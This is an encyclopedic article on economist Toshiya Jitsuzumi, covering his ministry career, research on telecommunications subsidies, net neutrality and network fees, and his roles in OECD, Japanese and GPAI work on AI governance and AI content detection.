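# Toshiya Jitsuzumi: career, telecommunications research and work on AI governance

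## Who is Toshiya Jitsuzumi, and how did he move from the ministry to the university?

Toshiya Jitsuzumi (実積寿也) is a Japanese economist who studies telecommunications and the internet. He is a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, where he has taught since April 2017. Before his academic career he was an official at the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which then oversaw Japan's telephone industry. His best-known work is on the economics of net neutrality. He has also advised the Japanese government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. In recent years he has turned to the rules that governments should set for AI.

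Economists are interested in telecommunications because it differs from most industries. A company must lay cable and put up masts before it can serve its first customer, but each further customer costs it relatively little. Few firms can afford to start, so a handful usually share the market. Customers also share the network's capacity, so when a whole neighbourhood streams video at once, everyone's connection slows. In an interview with Chuo University (2020), Jitsuzumi called the internet an equipment industry and said that fifth-generation mobile service would need large amounts of optical fibre and more base stations. Somebody has to pay for this equipment, and whoever owns it gains some power over the people and businesses that depend on it.

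Net neutrality, a proposed limit on that power, is the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic without favouring or blocking particular content, services or senders. A mobile company that earns money from phone calls, for example, would breach it by slowing down a free calling app. Supporters want equal treatment for all users, while critics worry that the restrictions would make it harder for private companies to provide the service. Jitsuzumi treats the dispute as combining two older economic problems, congestion and the abuse of market power, according to a 2011 abstract in Chuo University's *JITSUZUMI Toshiya*, the English version of his curriculum vitae.

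### From official to professor

Jitsuzumi graduated from the law faculty of the University of Tokyo in March 1986 and joined the ministry the following month. Chuo University's fuller Japanese curriculum vitae, *実積 寿也*, shows no break in his service before 2000, so he was presumably still at the ministry when he completed an MBA in finance at New York University in May 1991. In June 1995 he moved to the ministry's research institute as a senior researcher in telecommunications economics.

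He became a researcher there five years before he held a university post, and used economics to study questions that regulators face. His first listed publication, in 1996, was a study of telecommuting. He then wrote about the spread of mobile phones, the price of calls and German telecommunications law, and contributed to a volume on spectrum auctions, in which governments sell the right to use radio frequencies. In 1999, he and Hitoshi Mitomo, a frequent co-author since, published a paper on how working from home might affect crowding on Tokyo's trains.

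Nagasaki University appointed him associate professor of economics in July 2000. While there, he earned a doctorate from Waseda University in March 2003 with a thesis on when investment in information technology pays off. He then spent eight months as a department head at the research institute of Japan Post, the public corporation that ran the postal service, before Kyushu University hired him in March 2004. Kyushu made him a full professor in April 2009, and he left for Chuo University in 2017. He headed Chuo's Graduate School of Policy Studies from April 2019 to October 2021.

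The Social Science Research Council, an American research funder, says in its short profile *Toshiya Jitsuzumi* that he worked at the ministry for 18 years. The dates in the university's record add up to a little over 14, from April 1986 to July 2000, even with the research institute included. The total reaches 18 only if the count continues to March 2004, which takes in three years at Nagasaki and the months at Japan Post. The ministry may have lent him to Nagasaki and expected him back, which would also explain his return to a postal institute in 2003, but neither record mentions a secondment, so 14 years is the safer figure.

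In 2006 the same council awarded him an Abe Fellowship, which it sponsors with the Japan Foundation Center for Global Partnership, to compare national policies on broadband infrastructure, competition and net neutrality. The fellowship helped to pay for his year as a visiting scholar at the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information, part of Columbia University's business school in New York, from September 2007 to September 2008. That year seems to have set the direction of his later work. The earliest conference papers on net neutrality in his curriculum vitae date from June and September 2008. Before that, his subjects were mostly telephones, the post, railways and the use of computers in business.

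### Did computers pay?

The computer research started from the puzzle of why American firms' heavy spending on information technology in the 1980s had hardly moved national productivity figures. The economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in those figures. By the early 1990s the puzzle seemed to have gone away in the United States, but it remained in Japan, where firms had invested on a huge scale without any visible effect on growth.

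Jitsuzumi, Mitomo and Hajime Oniki took this up in *Micro-Macro Linkages Between IT Investment and Macroeconomic Impact* (2002). They proposed that a benefit has to travel from the firm to its industry and then to the whole economy, and that it can be lost at any stage. They used American experience to list the factors that might matter and checked them against data on Japanese companies. According to the abstract that Chuo University reproduces, IT investment raised firms' productivity but made no significant positive contribution to their profitability. The two results are compatible, since a firm that produces more per worker may have to pass the gain on to its customers in lower prices. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that the effect was zero. The study found that some of the management changes meant to accompany computers, such as cutting out layers of hierarchy,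 had not brought the expected benefits in Japan, and the three researchers partly attributed the Japanese puzzle to this.

Jitsuzumi published a book on the same subject in 2005. The following year it won a prize from the Japan Section of the Regional Science Association International, a society that studies regional economies.

### How large should a subsidy be?

His other main line of early work, mostly with the economist Akihiro Nakamura, dealt with public subsidies for companies that provide a service the community wants but struggle to make a profit. The easy way to help such a company is to cover its loss. Until 1997, Japan did this for small local railways, with national and local government splitting the annual operating deficit of qualifying lines. But a manager has little reason to reduce a deficit that the state will cover.

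Jitsuzumi and Nakamura (2003), in *Measuring DEA efficiency in cable television network facilities*, examined this problem in the cable television industry, which was changing from a relay for broadcast television into a carrier of broadband. They set out the flaws of aid based on a company's accounts and proposed an alternative without the disincentive. Their alternative used data envelopment analysis (DEA), a way of comparing organisations that turn several inputs into one or more outputs.

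In an invented example, three railways, A, B and C, provide the same amount of passenger transport in a year. A employs 20 people and spends 80 million yen on everything else. B employs 60 people and spends 40 million, and C employs 60 and spends 90 million. A uses fewer staff and B spends less on other things, so neither is plainly better. But an imaginary railway made up of half of A and half of B would provide the same output with 40 people and 60 million yen, exactly two-thirds of what C uses. A and B therefore score 1, and C scores 0.67, meaning that C could in principle do its present job with a third less of both inputs.

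More generally, for each firm the analyst finds the smallest number θ such that some weighted average of the firms in the sample produces at least as much as that firm with no more than θ times its inputs. The analyst doesn't have to specify beforehand how a railway should turn staff and track into journeys, because each firm is compared with the best performers in the sample.

C's manager might fairly object to the comparison if B runs through a busy suburb while A and C cross equally empty countryside. The analyst can then run it again without B. A spends 80 million yen where C spends 90 million, so C now scores 0.89. The shortfall from 1 to 0.89 comes from C's management. The rest, from 0.89 to 0.67, comes from where C has to operate, and a subsidy can cover that part without rewarding waste.

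Jitsuzumi and Nakamura (2010), in *Causes of inefficiency in Japanese railways*, applied this reasoning to 53 passenger operators in greater Tokyo, the Kinki region around Osaka, and Kyushu, using data from 1998 to 2003. The inputs were staff, fixed assets and other operating spending. The outputs were passenger-kilometres and an index of how fast local incomes grew compared with areas without a railway. They used traffic density on the line as the condition outside a manager's control. They then used each firm's own unit costs to convert the gaps into yen.

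On average, they attributed about 35% of operators' actual costs to internal inefficiency and 10% to unfavourable surroundings. They attributed about another 10% to a poor mix of inputs, such as too many staff for the equipment, and only 1% to operating at the wrong size. The poor mix of inputs accounted for 22% of costs at railways in joint public and private ownership, but under 4% at private ones.

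The Miki railway, a tiny line in the Kinki region, shows how the rule could work in practice. It lost 64 million yen in 2004, and the municipality reimbursed all of it. Jitsuzumi and Nakamura put the cost of Miki's unfavourable location at 1.4 million yen and warned that the actual payment might send its managers the wrong message. But they noted that their formula compensates only for location, and that a railway has fixed costs that fares may never cover even when it is well run. A rough calculation suggests that even a perfectly managed Miki would probably have lost money. Its yearly costs averaged 92 million yen over the study period, so a loss of 64 million implies revenue of around 28 million, which is less than the model's estimate of 39 million for its best achievable cost. A payment of 1.4 million yen would not have kept the line open.

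The two economists themselves reported a more serious difficulty. They got very different results when they ran their data through an adapted version of a rival method. That method, devised by Junming Liu and Kaoru Tone, uses a statistical model to separate the effect of surroundings from that of management.

| Average share of actual cost | Jitsuzumi and Nakamura's method | Liu and Tone's method |
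|---|---|---|
| Internal inefficiency and poor mix of inputs | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| Unfavourable surroundings | 9.8% | 36.8% |
| Wrong size of operation | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Cost that remains | 43.8% | 55.3% |

Managers are to blame for most of the excess cost under one method and hardly any of it under the other. Since the proposed subsidy equals the part attributed to surroundings, the choice of method would change the average payment nearly fourfold. Jitsuzumi and Nakamura left open which method is more accurate. They also conceded that such scores depend heavily on how the model is set up, and that company accounts record what assets once cost rather than what they could earn in another use. The case against simply paying off deficits does not depend on these numbers, but a ministry could not have relied on them to decide how much to pay instead.

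### Textbooks, grants and the turn towards AI

Jitsuzumi's textbook *The Economics of the Telecommunications Industry* (通信産業の経済学) has appeared in three editions, in 2010, 2013 and 2019. He called the second "2.0" and the third "R1", presumably for 2019, the first year of Japan's Reiwa era. The first edition won him a second book prize from the regional science society in 2011. His 2013 book on the economics of network neutrality won the annual prize of Japan's society for public utility economics. In 2020 he received an award for services to information and communications from the council that organises Japan's annual promotion month for the field.

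His research grants show his interests moving in the same direction. *JITSUZUMI Toshiya*, his entry in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists eight publicly funded projects, four of which he led. The first of those four, from 2005, compared how regulation had developed in telecommunications, the post and other network industries. The other three ran consecutively from 2010 to 2020 and concerned what he calls the broadband ecosystem, made up of network owners, the companies that sell video or calls over other people's networks, and the users who pay both. Outside that list, in 2017 he joined a project on protecting minors from online risks, and since 2021 he has taken part in a Canadian-funded study of how concentrated media and internet ownership has become.

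He remains a member of the International Telecommunications Society and of Japanese societies for communications research, public utilities and information law. In October 2023 he joined the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US-based learned society made up largely of computer scientists, and in February 2025 he joined a Japanese association for internet law. In March 2025 he left the regional science society that had twice honoured his books, along with its international parent. His membership of the AI association suggests an interest in the field rather than expertise in it. He approaches AI as an economist of regulation, and nothing in his training or publications makes him a computer scientist.

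He described the shift in the 2020 interview, where he named AI as one of his three main interests, alongside net neutrality and education about online risks. He wanted to find out which new rules society and the economy would need for AI. His students may write about any subject as long as they support their claims with data. One student that year, for example, was working out how to get more people to eat insects.

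Chuo University's *TEACHING STAFF 2026* lists him as professor of telecommunications economics in the Graduate School of Policy Studies. In his research statement there, he expects digital technology to open new economic frontiers but worries that very large companies will monopolise them and do society serious harm. His keywords are net neutrality, platform regulation and AI policy. The older Social Science Research Council profile lists only net neutrality and platform regulation as his current focus.

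## What has he found about net neutrality and who should pay for networks?

Jitsuzumi's account of net neutrality begins with congestion, which transport economists study on crowded roads. Anyone who adds to it delays other people without paying for the delay. These economists usually recommend charging more at busy times, which moves some traffic to quieter hours and gives the operator both the money and a reason to add capacity.

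An internet service provider (ISP) with little competition could slow down a service that competes with its own and call it congestion control. So the more easily customers can switch providers, the more a government can trust ISPs to manage their own traffic.

Jitsuzumi wants to rely on markets as far as possible, with the government stepping in only where they fail. In the abstract of a December 2014 paper, which Chuo University reproduces, he names one such failure as best-effort service, in which an ISP advertises a maximum speed but guarantees none. Suppose two ISPs both advertise 100 megabits per second at the same price. One has spent heavily on its network and delivers 60 in the evening, while the other delivers 20. A buyer who compares the advertisements sees no difference, so the better ISP can't charge extra to recover what it spent and has little reason to invest more.

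He concluded that ISPs invest too little, and that disclosing actual speeds and sharing the figures among everyone concerned would remedy this. He also called for pricing that reflects the two groups an ISP serves, its users and the companies that send them content. The National Institute of Informatics lists his 2013 book, *The Economics of Network Neutrality* (ネットワーク中立性の経済学), with a subtitle meaning "an analysis of communication quality".

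### Japan's co-regulation and its two conditions

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), the successor to the ministry where he had worked, chose a light approach in 2007. Its working group let ISPs decide how to handle rising traffic and left any charge on content companies to voluntary negotiation. It proposed co-regulation for the most contentious tool, packet shaping, in which an ISP deliberately slows some traffic. The industry would write the detailed rules, and the ministry would provide legal oversight.

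The industry published its guideline in May 2008. Under the guideline, ISPs should normally respond to traffic growth by adding capacity, and use traffic shaping only as an exception. An ISP must have objective data showing that congestion exists and must tell customers how it deals with the congestion. It may slow an application that uses too much capacity, but may not block it.

MIC thought it could rely on this approach because the market looked competitive. The regional companies of NTT, the former telephone monopoly, had to open their lines to rival ISPs and could not act as ISPs themselves. But Jitsuzumi (2014), in *Prerequisites for a Network Neutrality Solution*, argued that the approach works only if ISPs compete for existing as well as new customers and users understand the quality of what they buy. Without that understanding, he wrote, co-regulation is "nothing more than an armchair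 theory", because uninformed users cannot help decide whose traffic should get lower priority. Jitsuzumi (2013), in *Consumer Preferences for Mobile Broadband Quality in Japan*, had also objected that too few of the affected groups took part and that the scheme had no means of enforcement.

### Do users know what they are buying?

In 2009 he surveyed fixed-line users online, and he published the results in *An Analysis of Consumers' Perceptions of Quality of Service* (2011). Of the respondents, 49% said that the quality of their connection affected how satisfied they were. Fibre users and people who had experienced congestion were more likely to say this, and those who said it were more likely to change ISP for better quality. This made Jitsuzumi optimistic that ISPs would have more reason to compete on speed as fibre spread and networks filled up. A single survey can't establish that, because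 people who already cared about speed may have bought fibre for that reason.

Japanese fixed lines delivered on average 25.6% of their advertised speed in November 2009 and 27.4% in January 2011. The comparable figures were 46.0% in Britain and 51.3% in the United States. Jitsuzumi read this as poorer quality in Japan, but the percentages measure how much advertisements exaggerate, not how fast the lines are. A line advertised at 100 megabits per second that delivers a quarter of that speed is still faster than one advertised at 10 that delivers half.

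The January 2011 figure comes from his comparison of fixed and mobile preferences, a web survey with 768 valid responses. "Mobile" here meant going online away from home by means other than a third- or fourth-generation mobile phone, and only 219 respondents had ever done it. He asked each person whether they would pay an extra monthly sum, picked at random between 100 and 7,000 yen, for a guaranteed speed at home. In a second question, he offered their usual home speed along their route to work. Because different people saw different prices, he could estimate how quickly demand fell as the price rose.

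On average, respondents would pay 832 yen a month for the guarantee at home and 471 yen for the service on their commute. The medians were only 127 and 61 yen, so a minority willing to pay much more pulled up the averages. Recent users of mobile computing would pay more, 1,287 and 864 yen on average. Jitsuzumi warned against comparing the home and commuting figures directly, because they concern different improvements. He compared the commuting figure with the 500 to 1,500 yen that people already paid for fixed service. He concluded that users valued mobile quality less, and that MIC or the ISPs should consider separate rules for it.

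That conclusion is based on hypothetical purchases and leaves out smartphones. He conceded that separate rules might confuse people who move between networks without noticing. He also advised policymakers to repeat such surveys because preferences would change. By the end of 2018 he accepted that ordinary users in Japan had come to value mobile broadband more than fixed.

### Can customers leave?

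MIC relied partly on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to judge whether ISPs compete. The index adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Japan's ISP market scored only 1,289 in March 2011, and the ministry saw no immediate threat to competition.

The index leaves out the cost of switching providers, as an invented example shows. Four ISPs have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, so the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, whatever it costs to switch between them. One ISP charges 500 yen a month less than the others, but switching to it costs a customer 10,000 yen in fees, equipment and lost time, which takes 20 months to recover. Customers who expect to move house sooner than that will stay with their current ISP, which can go on charging the extra 500 yen.

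In Japan at the time, customers who left an ISP usually lost the email address that came with the contract. This was a nuisance because many shopping sites didn't accept free webmail addresses as identification. Some people also needed a new line into the house. Jitsuzumi estimated the total burden of switching in two ways.

His first method came from the economist Oz Shy and needs only prices and customer numbers. It assumes that each ISP charges as much as it can without making it profitable for a rival to undercut it. In another invented case, a large ISP with 30,000 customers and a small one with 10,000 both charge 1,200 yen a month, so the small one earns 12 million yen. To win over the large one's customers, the small one must cut its price by the switching cost, S. It would then have 40,000 customers paying 1,200 − S yen each. Under the method's assumption, this would also bring in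 12 million yen, so S is 900 yen. In general, S = p₁ − p₂N₂/(N₁ + N₂), where p is the price, N is the number of customers, and company 2 is the one that would undercut.

He applied this formula to data on 48 ISPs from September 2011. For contracts that did not include the line itself, ISPs in the NTT group needed to offer an average discount of 485 yen to win a rival's customer, compared with 710 yen for those of other telecommunications companies and 725 yen for those of technology companies. He described these sums as almost as large as the monthly fee. That seems overstated, since eight of the companies he listed charged 1,260 yen and the discount is given only once. When prices are equal, the formula also produces a smaller required discount for a larger company, so NTT's advantage may partly reflect its size. Jitsuzumi expected the formula to understate the true costs because it ignores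 the low prices that ISPs offer to attract new customers.

The second method was a survey of internet users in the Kanto region around Tokyo in March and April 2012, with 704 valid responses. Respondents measured their own connection speed, then chose between keeping their current service and three offers that differed in ISP type, speed and discount. From these choices he worked out how much cheaper per month a new ISP would have to be for the average respondent to be equally happy to switch or stay.

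| Monthly discount needed (yen) | To an NTT-group ISP | To another telecommunications or cable company | To a technology company's ISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an NTT-group ISP | 580 | 1,876 | 1,685 |
| From another telecommunications or cable company | 1,227 | 1,229 | 1,685 |
| From a technology company's ISP | 1,227 | 1,876 | 1,038 |

On these figures, an outsider that charged 1,260 yen would have to pay NTT's customers to take its service. Better quality would help only a little. Respondents valued an extra megabit per second at 6.74 yen a month, so a rival would need to be about 180 megabits per second faster to make up for 1,227 yen. Many plans at the time advertised a maximum of 100 megabits per second.

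The two sets of results differ greatly. A monthly discount of 1,227 yen adds up to about 24,500 yen over 20 months, compared with a one-off payment of several hundred yen under Shy's method. Jitsuzumi preferred the survey, though he did not convert its figures into lump sums, which would have required estimating how long customers stay. The survey may also count habit or brand loyalty as a switching cost. Its exact figures are therefore less reliable than his broader point that a market can have a low concentration index even when customers rarely switch.

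He found weaknesses in the other condition too. About 51% of respondents had chosen their ISP mainly for its low price, and under 10% for its quality. Besides mandatory disclosure, he proposed an "ISP sommelier", a specialist who would turn technical data into advice. The idea appealed to 37% of respondents, but only 1.6% of them were willing to pay for it, so he wanted regulators to support the service.

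### Measured speeds and zero-rating

Jitsuzumi returned to the gap between advertised and actual speeds in a peer-reviewed March 2022 article, which analyses measurements of fixed lines from 2009 to 2020. Official policy has since moved somewhat towards his remedy. In May 2024 MIC opened a consultation on a guideline for measuring the quality of fixed broadband, and an association of consumer advisers replied that published results would help people choose the right service.

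The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, describes a survey of users in *Japan's Broadband Paradox*. Nearly 60% of respondents did not know what "best-effort" meant, and over a quarter could not recall the speed of their own plan. People on more expensive plans received a smaller share of the promised speed. The Internet Society partly blames Japan's non-binding guidelines, which let ISPs advertise theoretical maximum speeds as long as they add a disclaimer.

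Mobile networks raised a different problem, zero-rating, in which an operator does not count the data used by chosen services against a customer's allowance. A music app that uses no allowance has an advantage over one that does, even if both run at the same speed. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in its guideline on zero-rating that some operators hope the practice will help pay for new infrastructure.

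Jitsuzumi's view of zero-rating depends on who offers it. A dominant operator could use it to decide which apps succeed, while a small one could use it to attract customers from larger rivals. In Japan, small operators without their own networks were the first to offer zero-rating, starting with a photo-printing offer in June 2015. When he surveyed users in January 2018, 7.1% had a zero-rated plan and another 20.9% knew of the option. SoftBank, one of the three big network operators, began offering zero-rating in September 2018.

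By then the three held 89.4% of the retail mobile market, and he warned MIC that it could no longer count on competition to keep networks neutral. His peer-reviewed article from December 2019 examines how much Japanese consumers value zero-rating. An offer can be popular and still harm competition, so consumer valuation alone can't justify allowing zero-rating.

### Netflix against SK Broadband

Jitsuzumi (2021) argued in slides for an internet governance meeting that a ban on charging content companies would not put them on an equal footing either. A large company can reach viewers faster without special treatment from an ISP by storing copies of its films close to them. It can rent this storage or, like Netflix, build its own. Either the content company or the ISP can have more bargaining power. In 2013 Netflix offered its highest-definition video only to customers of ISPs that connected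 to its delivery system, but a year later it was complaining about having to pay the American cable company Comcast for a direct connection, known as paid peering.

The same dispute reached a court in South Korea in April 2020, when Netflix sued SK Broadband, a large ISP, and asked the Seoul Central District Court to confirm that it did not have to pay network costs. The court rejected the request in June 2021 and recognised an obligation to negotiate fees. Netflix appealed, but the companies settled in September 2023, before a higher court decided the question.

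Jitsuzumi applied his own economic model to the dispute in *Model analysis on the economic impact of paid peering* (2024), published in *Telecommunications Policy*. An independent study by Nikkhah and Jordan, *A Two-Sided Model of Paid Peering*, shows the general mechanism. In their model, a profit-maximizing ISP sets prices for both its broadband customers and the content companies that connect to it. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *A two-sided model of paid peering*, the fee for content companies lowers the price of the ISP's premium plan but raises the price of video streaming, and premium customers who stream pay more in total.

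An invented example shows why. An ISP has 1,000 customers, 400 of whom subscribe to a video service. It charges the video company 300 yen a month per subscriber, or 120,000 yen in all, and the company adds the full 300 yen to its subscription price. If the ISP returns all the money equally to its customers, each broadband bill falls by 120 yen, so the 600 who don't subscribe to the video service are 120 yen better off and the 400 who do are 180 yen worse off. If the ISP keeps half the money, non-subscribers gain only 60 yen each, subscribers lose 240 yen each, and the ISP gains 60,000 yen from its own customers.

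### Should content companies pay?

Jitsuzumi supports network usage fees, at least for South Korea. In 2024, he presented a conference paper with Dae-Keun Cho and the telecommunications researcher Roslyn Layton that compared theories about these fees with what happened to Korean broadband investment and content. In a later journal article, *Broadband Network Usage Fees in South Korea*, Layton, Jitsuzumi and Cho (2026) found that many Korean companies had paid the fees since 2005 without harm to users or the content market. They credited the fees with supporting investment and called them a reasonable tool of broadband policy.

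In a commentary on the article, Layton argues that a handful of content companies generate 60 to 80% of the world's traffic. If they don't pay, she says, an ISP must recover the cost from all its customers, including those who never watch Netflix. She adds that most ISPs are too weak to make the largest companies pay. She cites Korea's content market, which exceeded 120 billion dollars in 2021, as evidence against the claim that fees do damage.

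Growth on that scale makes the gloomiest predictions hard to believe, but it doesn't show what the fees achieved. Korean television and music might have grown as fast, or faster, without the fees, and the country's excellent broadband might have been as good or better.

Opponents reply that users have already paid their ISP to deliver whatever they request, so a fee would charge twice for the same delivery. They also doubt that a regulator could find the right price. The American technology think tank ITIF says in *Consumers Are the Ones Who End Up Paying for Sending-Party-Pays Mandates* (2022) that a higher regulated fee may simply raise ISPs' profits. The outcome depends on how much users and content companies each gain from the other, which varies between services and over time.

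The consultancy Analysys Mason (2025) points out that networks outside South Korea have always negotiated their connections commercially. It cites a 2021 survey of more than 15 million agreements between networks, of which only 57 were asymmetric arrangements such as paid peering. That count gives a deal between two tiny networks the same weight as one between Netflix and Comcast, so it is a poor measure of how much traffic travels under paid agreements.

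Jitsuzumi's research supports part of the opponents' case. If customers rarely change ISP, as he found in Japan, a video company can reach them only through their current ISP, which can demand a high price. But some ISPs can be weak, as Layton describes, since a small ISP may need Netflix more than Netflix needs it. Whether a fee corrects an imbalance or exploits one depends on the companies involved, so his case-by-case approach to zero-rating fits better than a general rule for or against fees.

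Korean law has moved towards making content companies share responsibility. *Internet Impact Brief* (Gahnberg, de Guzman and colleagues, 2022) describes enacted and proposed amendments on network fees and the quality of service that content companies must ensure. The conflict has extended beyond one lawsuit to disputes involving Google and Facebook, which Jeong and Ali (2026) trace in *When Over-The-Top Is Over the Top*.

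In Europe, large telecommunications companies have asked for a "fair contribution" from the same firms. Jitsuzumi reviewed their campaign in a peer-reviewed article in December 2023. American trade policy has since made such fees harder to introduce. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union confirmed that it would not adopt or maintain network usage fees. South Korea made a weaker commitment that November, promising that its policies on such fees would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. It could still introduce a fee that Korean and foreign companies pay on the same terms.

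## What part has he played in national and international AI policy?

Jitsuzumi came to AI policy through bodies that already dealt with telecommunications. Government officials on the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) discussed subjects such as broadband, privacy and online security. The committee compared national policies and drafted standards for governments to adopt, but it could not pass laws. In 2017 he was a vice-chair of its working party on measurement and analysis, which deals with digital economy statistics. He was then a vice-chair of the whole committee in 2018 and 2019, according to the Social Science Research Council. In those two years the OECD wrote its Recommendation on AI, the first set of AI principles that governments agreed on internationally.

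### The OECD Recommendation of 2019

CDEP decided in May 2018 to set up an expert group, known as AIGO, to work out what the principles should cover. The group had 55 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. They included Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Marc Rotenberg, who ran an American privacy organisation. The OECD lists two members for Japan: Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, and Susumu Hirano, then dean of the Chuo graduate school that Jitsuzumi would later head. Jitsuzumi is not listed as a member or among the 17 other people the OECD thanks for their help.

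The committee then turned the experts' work into a draft Recommendation. It approved the draft in March 2019 and sent it to the OECD Council, where every member country has a seat. Ministers adopted it there in May. The Recommendation calls for AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. It is not legally binding, but governments are expected to try to follow it. The G20 adopted its own AI principles a month later.

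As a vice-chair, Jitsuzumi was involved at the committee stage, after the experts made their proposals and before the ministers made their decision. Vice-chairs help the chair prepare and steer the committee's work, but the national delegations have to agree on the text. The chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, had more influence because he also chaired the expert group. In its profile of Jitsuzumi, the OECD says that he "contributed to the discussion" on the Recommendation as a vice-chair, which is consistent with his role at that stage. The OECD also credits him with a key role in shaping global AI governance, but that is harder to support because neither the profile nor the other accounts of his career identify a passage that he proposed or changed.

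### Advising the Japanese government

Japan had raised the subject internationally in April 2016, when it hosted a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Takamatsu. That October MIC set up the Conference toward AI Network Society, an advisory body on the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that arise as AI systems are connected to networks. Its *Report 2022* (2022) lists its main products as draft guidelines for AI research and development, published in July 2017, draft principles for using AI, published in July 2018, and full guidelines for users, published in August 2019. The 2017 document's title included "for International Discussions", so Japan meant it for negotiations abroad as well as for its own companies.

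After 2019 the conference turned from writing principles to studying how organisations applied them. For the 2022 report it interviewed companies such as Panasonic, the online marketplace Mercari and the railway company JR West. It also held three sessions on the European Union's proposed AI law and reviewed its own guidelines, by then several years old.

Jitsuzumi belongs to both the conference and its AI Governance Review Committee, according to MIC's conference and committee lists for August 2026. Sudoh chairs the conference, and Hirano is his deputy and chairs the committee. Sudoh and Hirano were Japan's two representatives in the OECD's expert group. The other members include executives from Fujitsu, NEC and Google, as well as a representative of a housewives' federation that campaigns for consumers.

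He was already a member of the conference in June 2023. He also appears on an earlier, undated list, made when his frequent co-author Hitoshi Mitomo was vice-chair. None of these lists gives the date he joined, so it is unclear whether he worked on the guidelines of 2017 to 2019.

In October 2022 he was a panellist at a Japan–Singapore roundtable on AI governance at Keio University in Tokyo, organised by MIC and Singapore's media and communications regulator. According to Chuo University, the participants discussed how to put "responsible AI" into practice. The university does not mention any resulting agreement.

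Chuo University's record of his work lists no seats on government councils for telecommunications or postal services. He may still have held one, because the record also omits his places on MIC's AI bodies. It does list comments he made on both subjects in the newspaper *Nikkei*. In November 2023, he argued that Japan should decide what it wants from telecommunications policy before it amends the law governing NTT, and in September 2024 he commented on plans to make it easier to raise postal charges.

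### The Global Partnership on AI and the detection of AI content

Jitsuzumi has served as one of the experts of the Global Partnership on AI and belonged to its project on social media governance. The partnership began in June 2020, bringing together governments, international organisations, companies and experts to run practical projects, while the OECD worked mainly on policy. The two combined their AI work in July 2024 under the partnership's name, with the OECD as host, as the OECD explains in *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025).

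That project's main argument is that people need a dependable way to tell whether a person or an AI system produced what they are reading or watching. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) argue that schools, courts, markets and newspapers rely on people standing behind what they write. Their argument doesn't depend on AI content being worse. A student can now hand in an essay she doesn't understand, and one campaigner can produce as much political comment as a large organisation.

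Jitsuzumi is the third of the paper's 17 authors, who also include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The paper does not list who wrote which part. It starts from a proposal that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its AI system's output, and make that detector public, before releasing the system. Several of the same people had made this proposal in a 2023 paper without Jitsuzumi. The group says that the idea helped to shape the EU's AI Act, though any such influence came from joint work.

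### Why detection is hard

A company can make its AI system's output detectable in several ways. It can add a watermark. In text, this means using a secret rule to nudge the system's choice between equally suitable words. A reader notices nothing, but over several paragraphs a detector that uses the rule will find unusually many of the favoured words. The company can also keep a private log of everything its system writes and compare a suspect text with it, as a plagiarism checker would. Or it can attach a protected record of where a file came from and how it was edited. Cameras can attach such records to real photographs too.

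All of these can fail. Rewording a text can destroy its watermark, though it is less effective against a log. Copying a picture may remove the record of its origin. Detectors that look for differences between human and machine writing have a more basic weakness, because a developer can use any difference a detector finds to train a new system without it. Anyone who can download a model and change its code can remove the part that adds the watermark.

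Wrongly flagging human work as AI-written is especially harmful. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000, and its detector catches 95% of those. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, the university makes 950 correct accusations and 90 false ones. If it wrongly flags 5%, 450 accusations are false, and almost a third of the accused students are innocent. Google DeepMind has reported detection rates of up to 95% for a text watermark, according to the OECD's *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, a summary by the partnership's group. But a teacher can't judge how far to trust an accusation from the detection rate alone. Knott and colleagues would put most effort into avoiding false accusations and would check whether these fall more heavily on some groups of people.

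Many texts also have more than one author. The group would not treat an essay as AI content just because its human author asked a chatbot to tidy it up. An outside detector can't easily tell how much the chatbot contributed, but the company that runs the chatbot can see the user's instructions. Better detectors will not settle how much AI involvement makes a text AI content. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a detector's score as a proxy for AI involvement, and warns that categories such as "human" and "AI-assisted" are not the same as actual authorship.

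Companies may also have commercial reasons not to help with detection. Knott and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI had held back a highly accurate detector for ChatGPT's text for two years. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival didn't. A company that acts alone could therefore lose customers, which is a good reason for a rule that applies to every company.

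### Who should have to check?

Knott and colleagues expect many organisations to use good detectors without being told to. A university wants employers to trust its degrees, and a consultancy wants clients to believe that its experts did the work. Search engines also have a reputation to protect, though Google faces so little competition that the group wants regulators to monitor it. Social media companies have less reason to use detectors, since they earn money from attention and American law does not generally hold them responsible for what users post.

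The group therefore wants the law to make social media companies scan everything that users post, if reliable detectors exist. The companies would have to label AI content and show it to fewer people when an account produces it in bulk to earn advertising money. Users could choose not to see it, and companies would publish how much they find. Newspapers and broadcasters would check their material too, but editors could still publish AI content if they labelled it. This division between what markets will do and what governments must require resembles Jitsuzumi's approach to net neutrality, which suggests that he would be comfortable with the argument but doesn't show that he wrote it.

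Two parts of the case are weaker. The group suggests that limiting a post written entirely by AI may not restrict the free expression of the person who shares it, because that person did not create it. But people also express opinions by sharing cartoons or articles that someone else made, and they can do the same with AI-written posts. The group also wants to stop developers from releasing the most capable models for anyone to download and modify. That would make watermarks harder to remove, but one country's ban can't recall copies already in circulation or stop a release elsewhere. It would also take useful models away from researchers and small companies, which is a large loss to accept for better labelling.

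### What the law now requires

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called the EU AI Act's detection requirements "currently unrealizable" with available tools. But the Act requires methods to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

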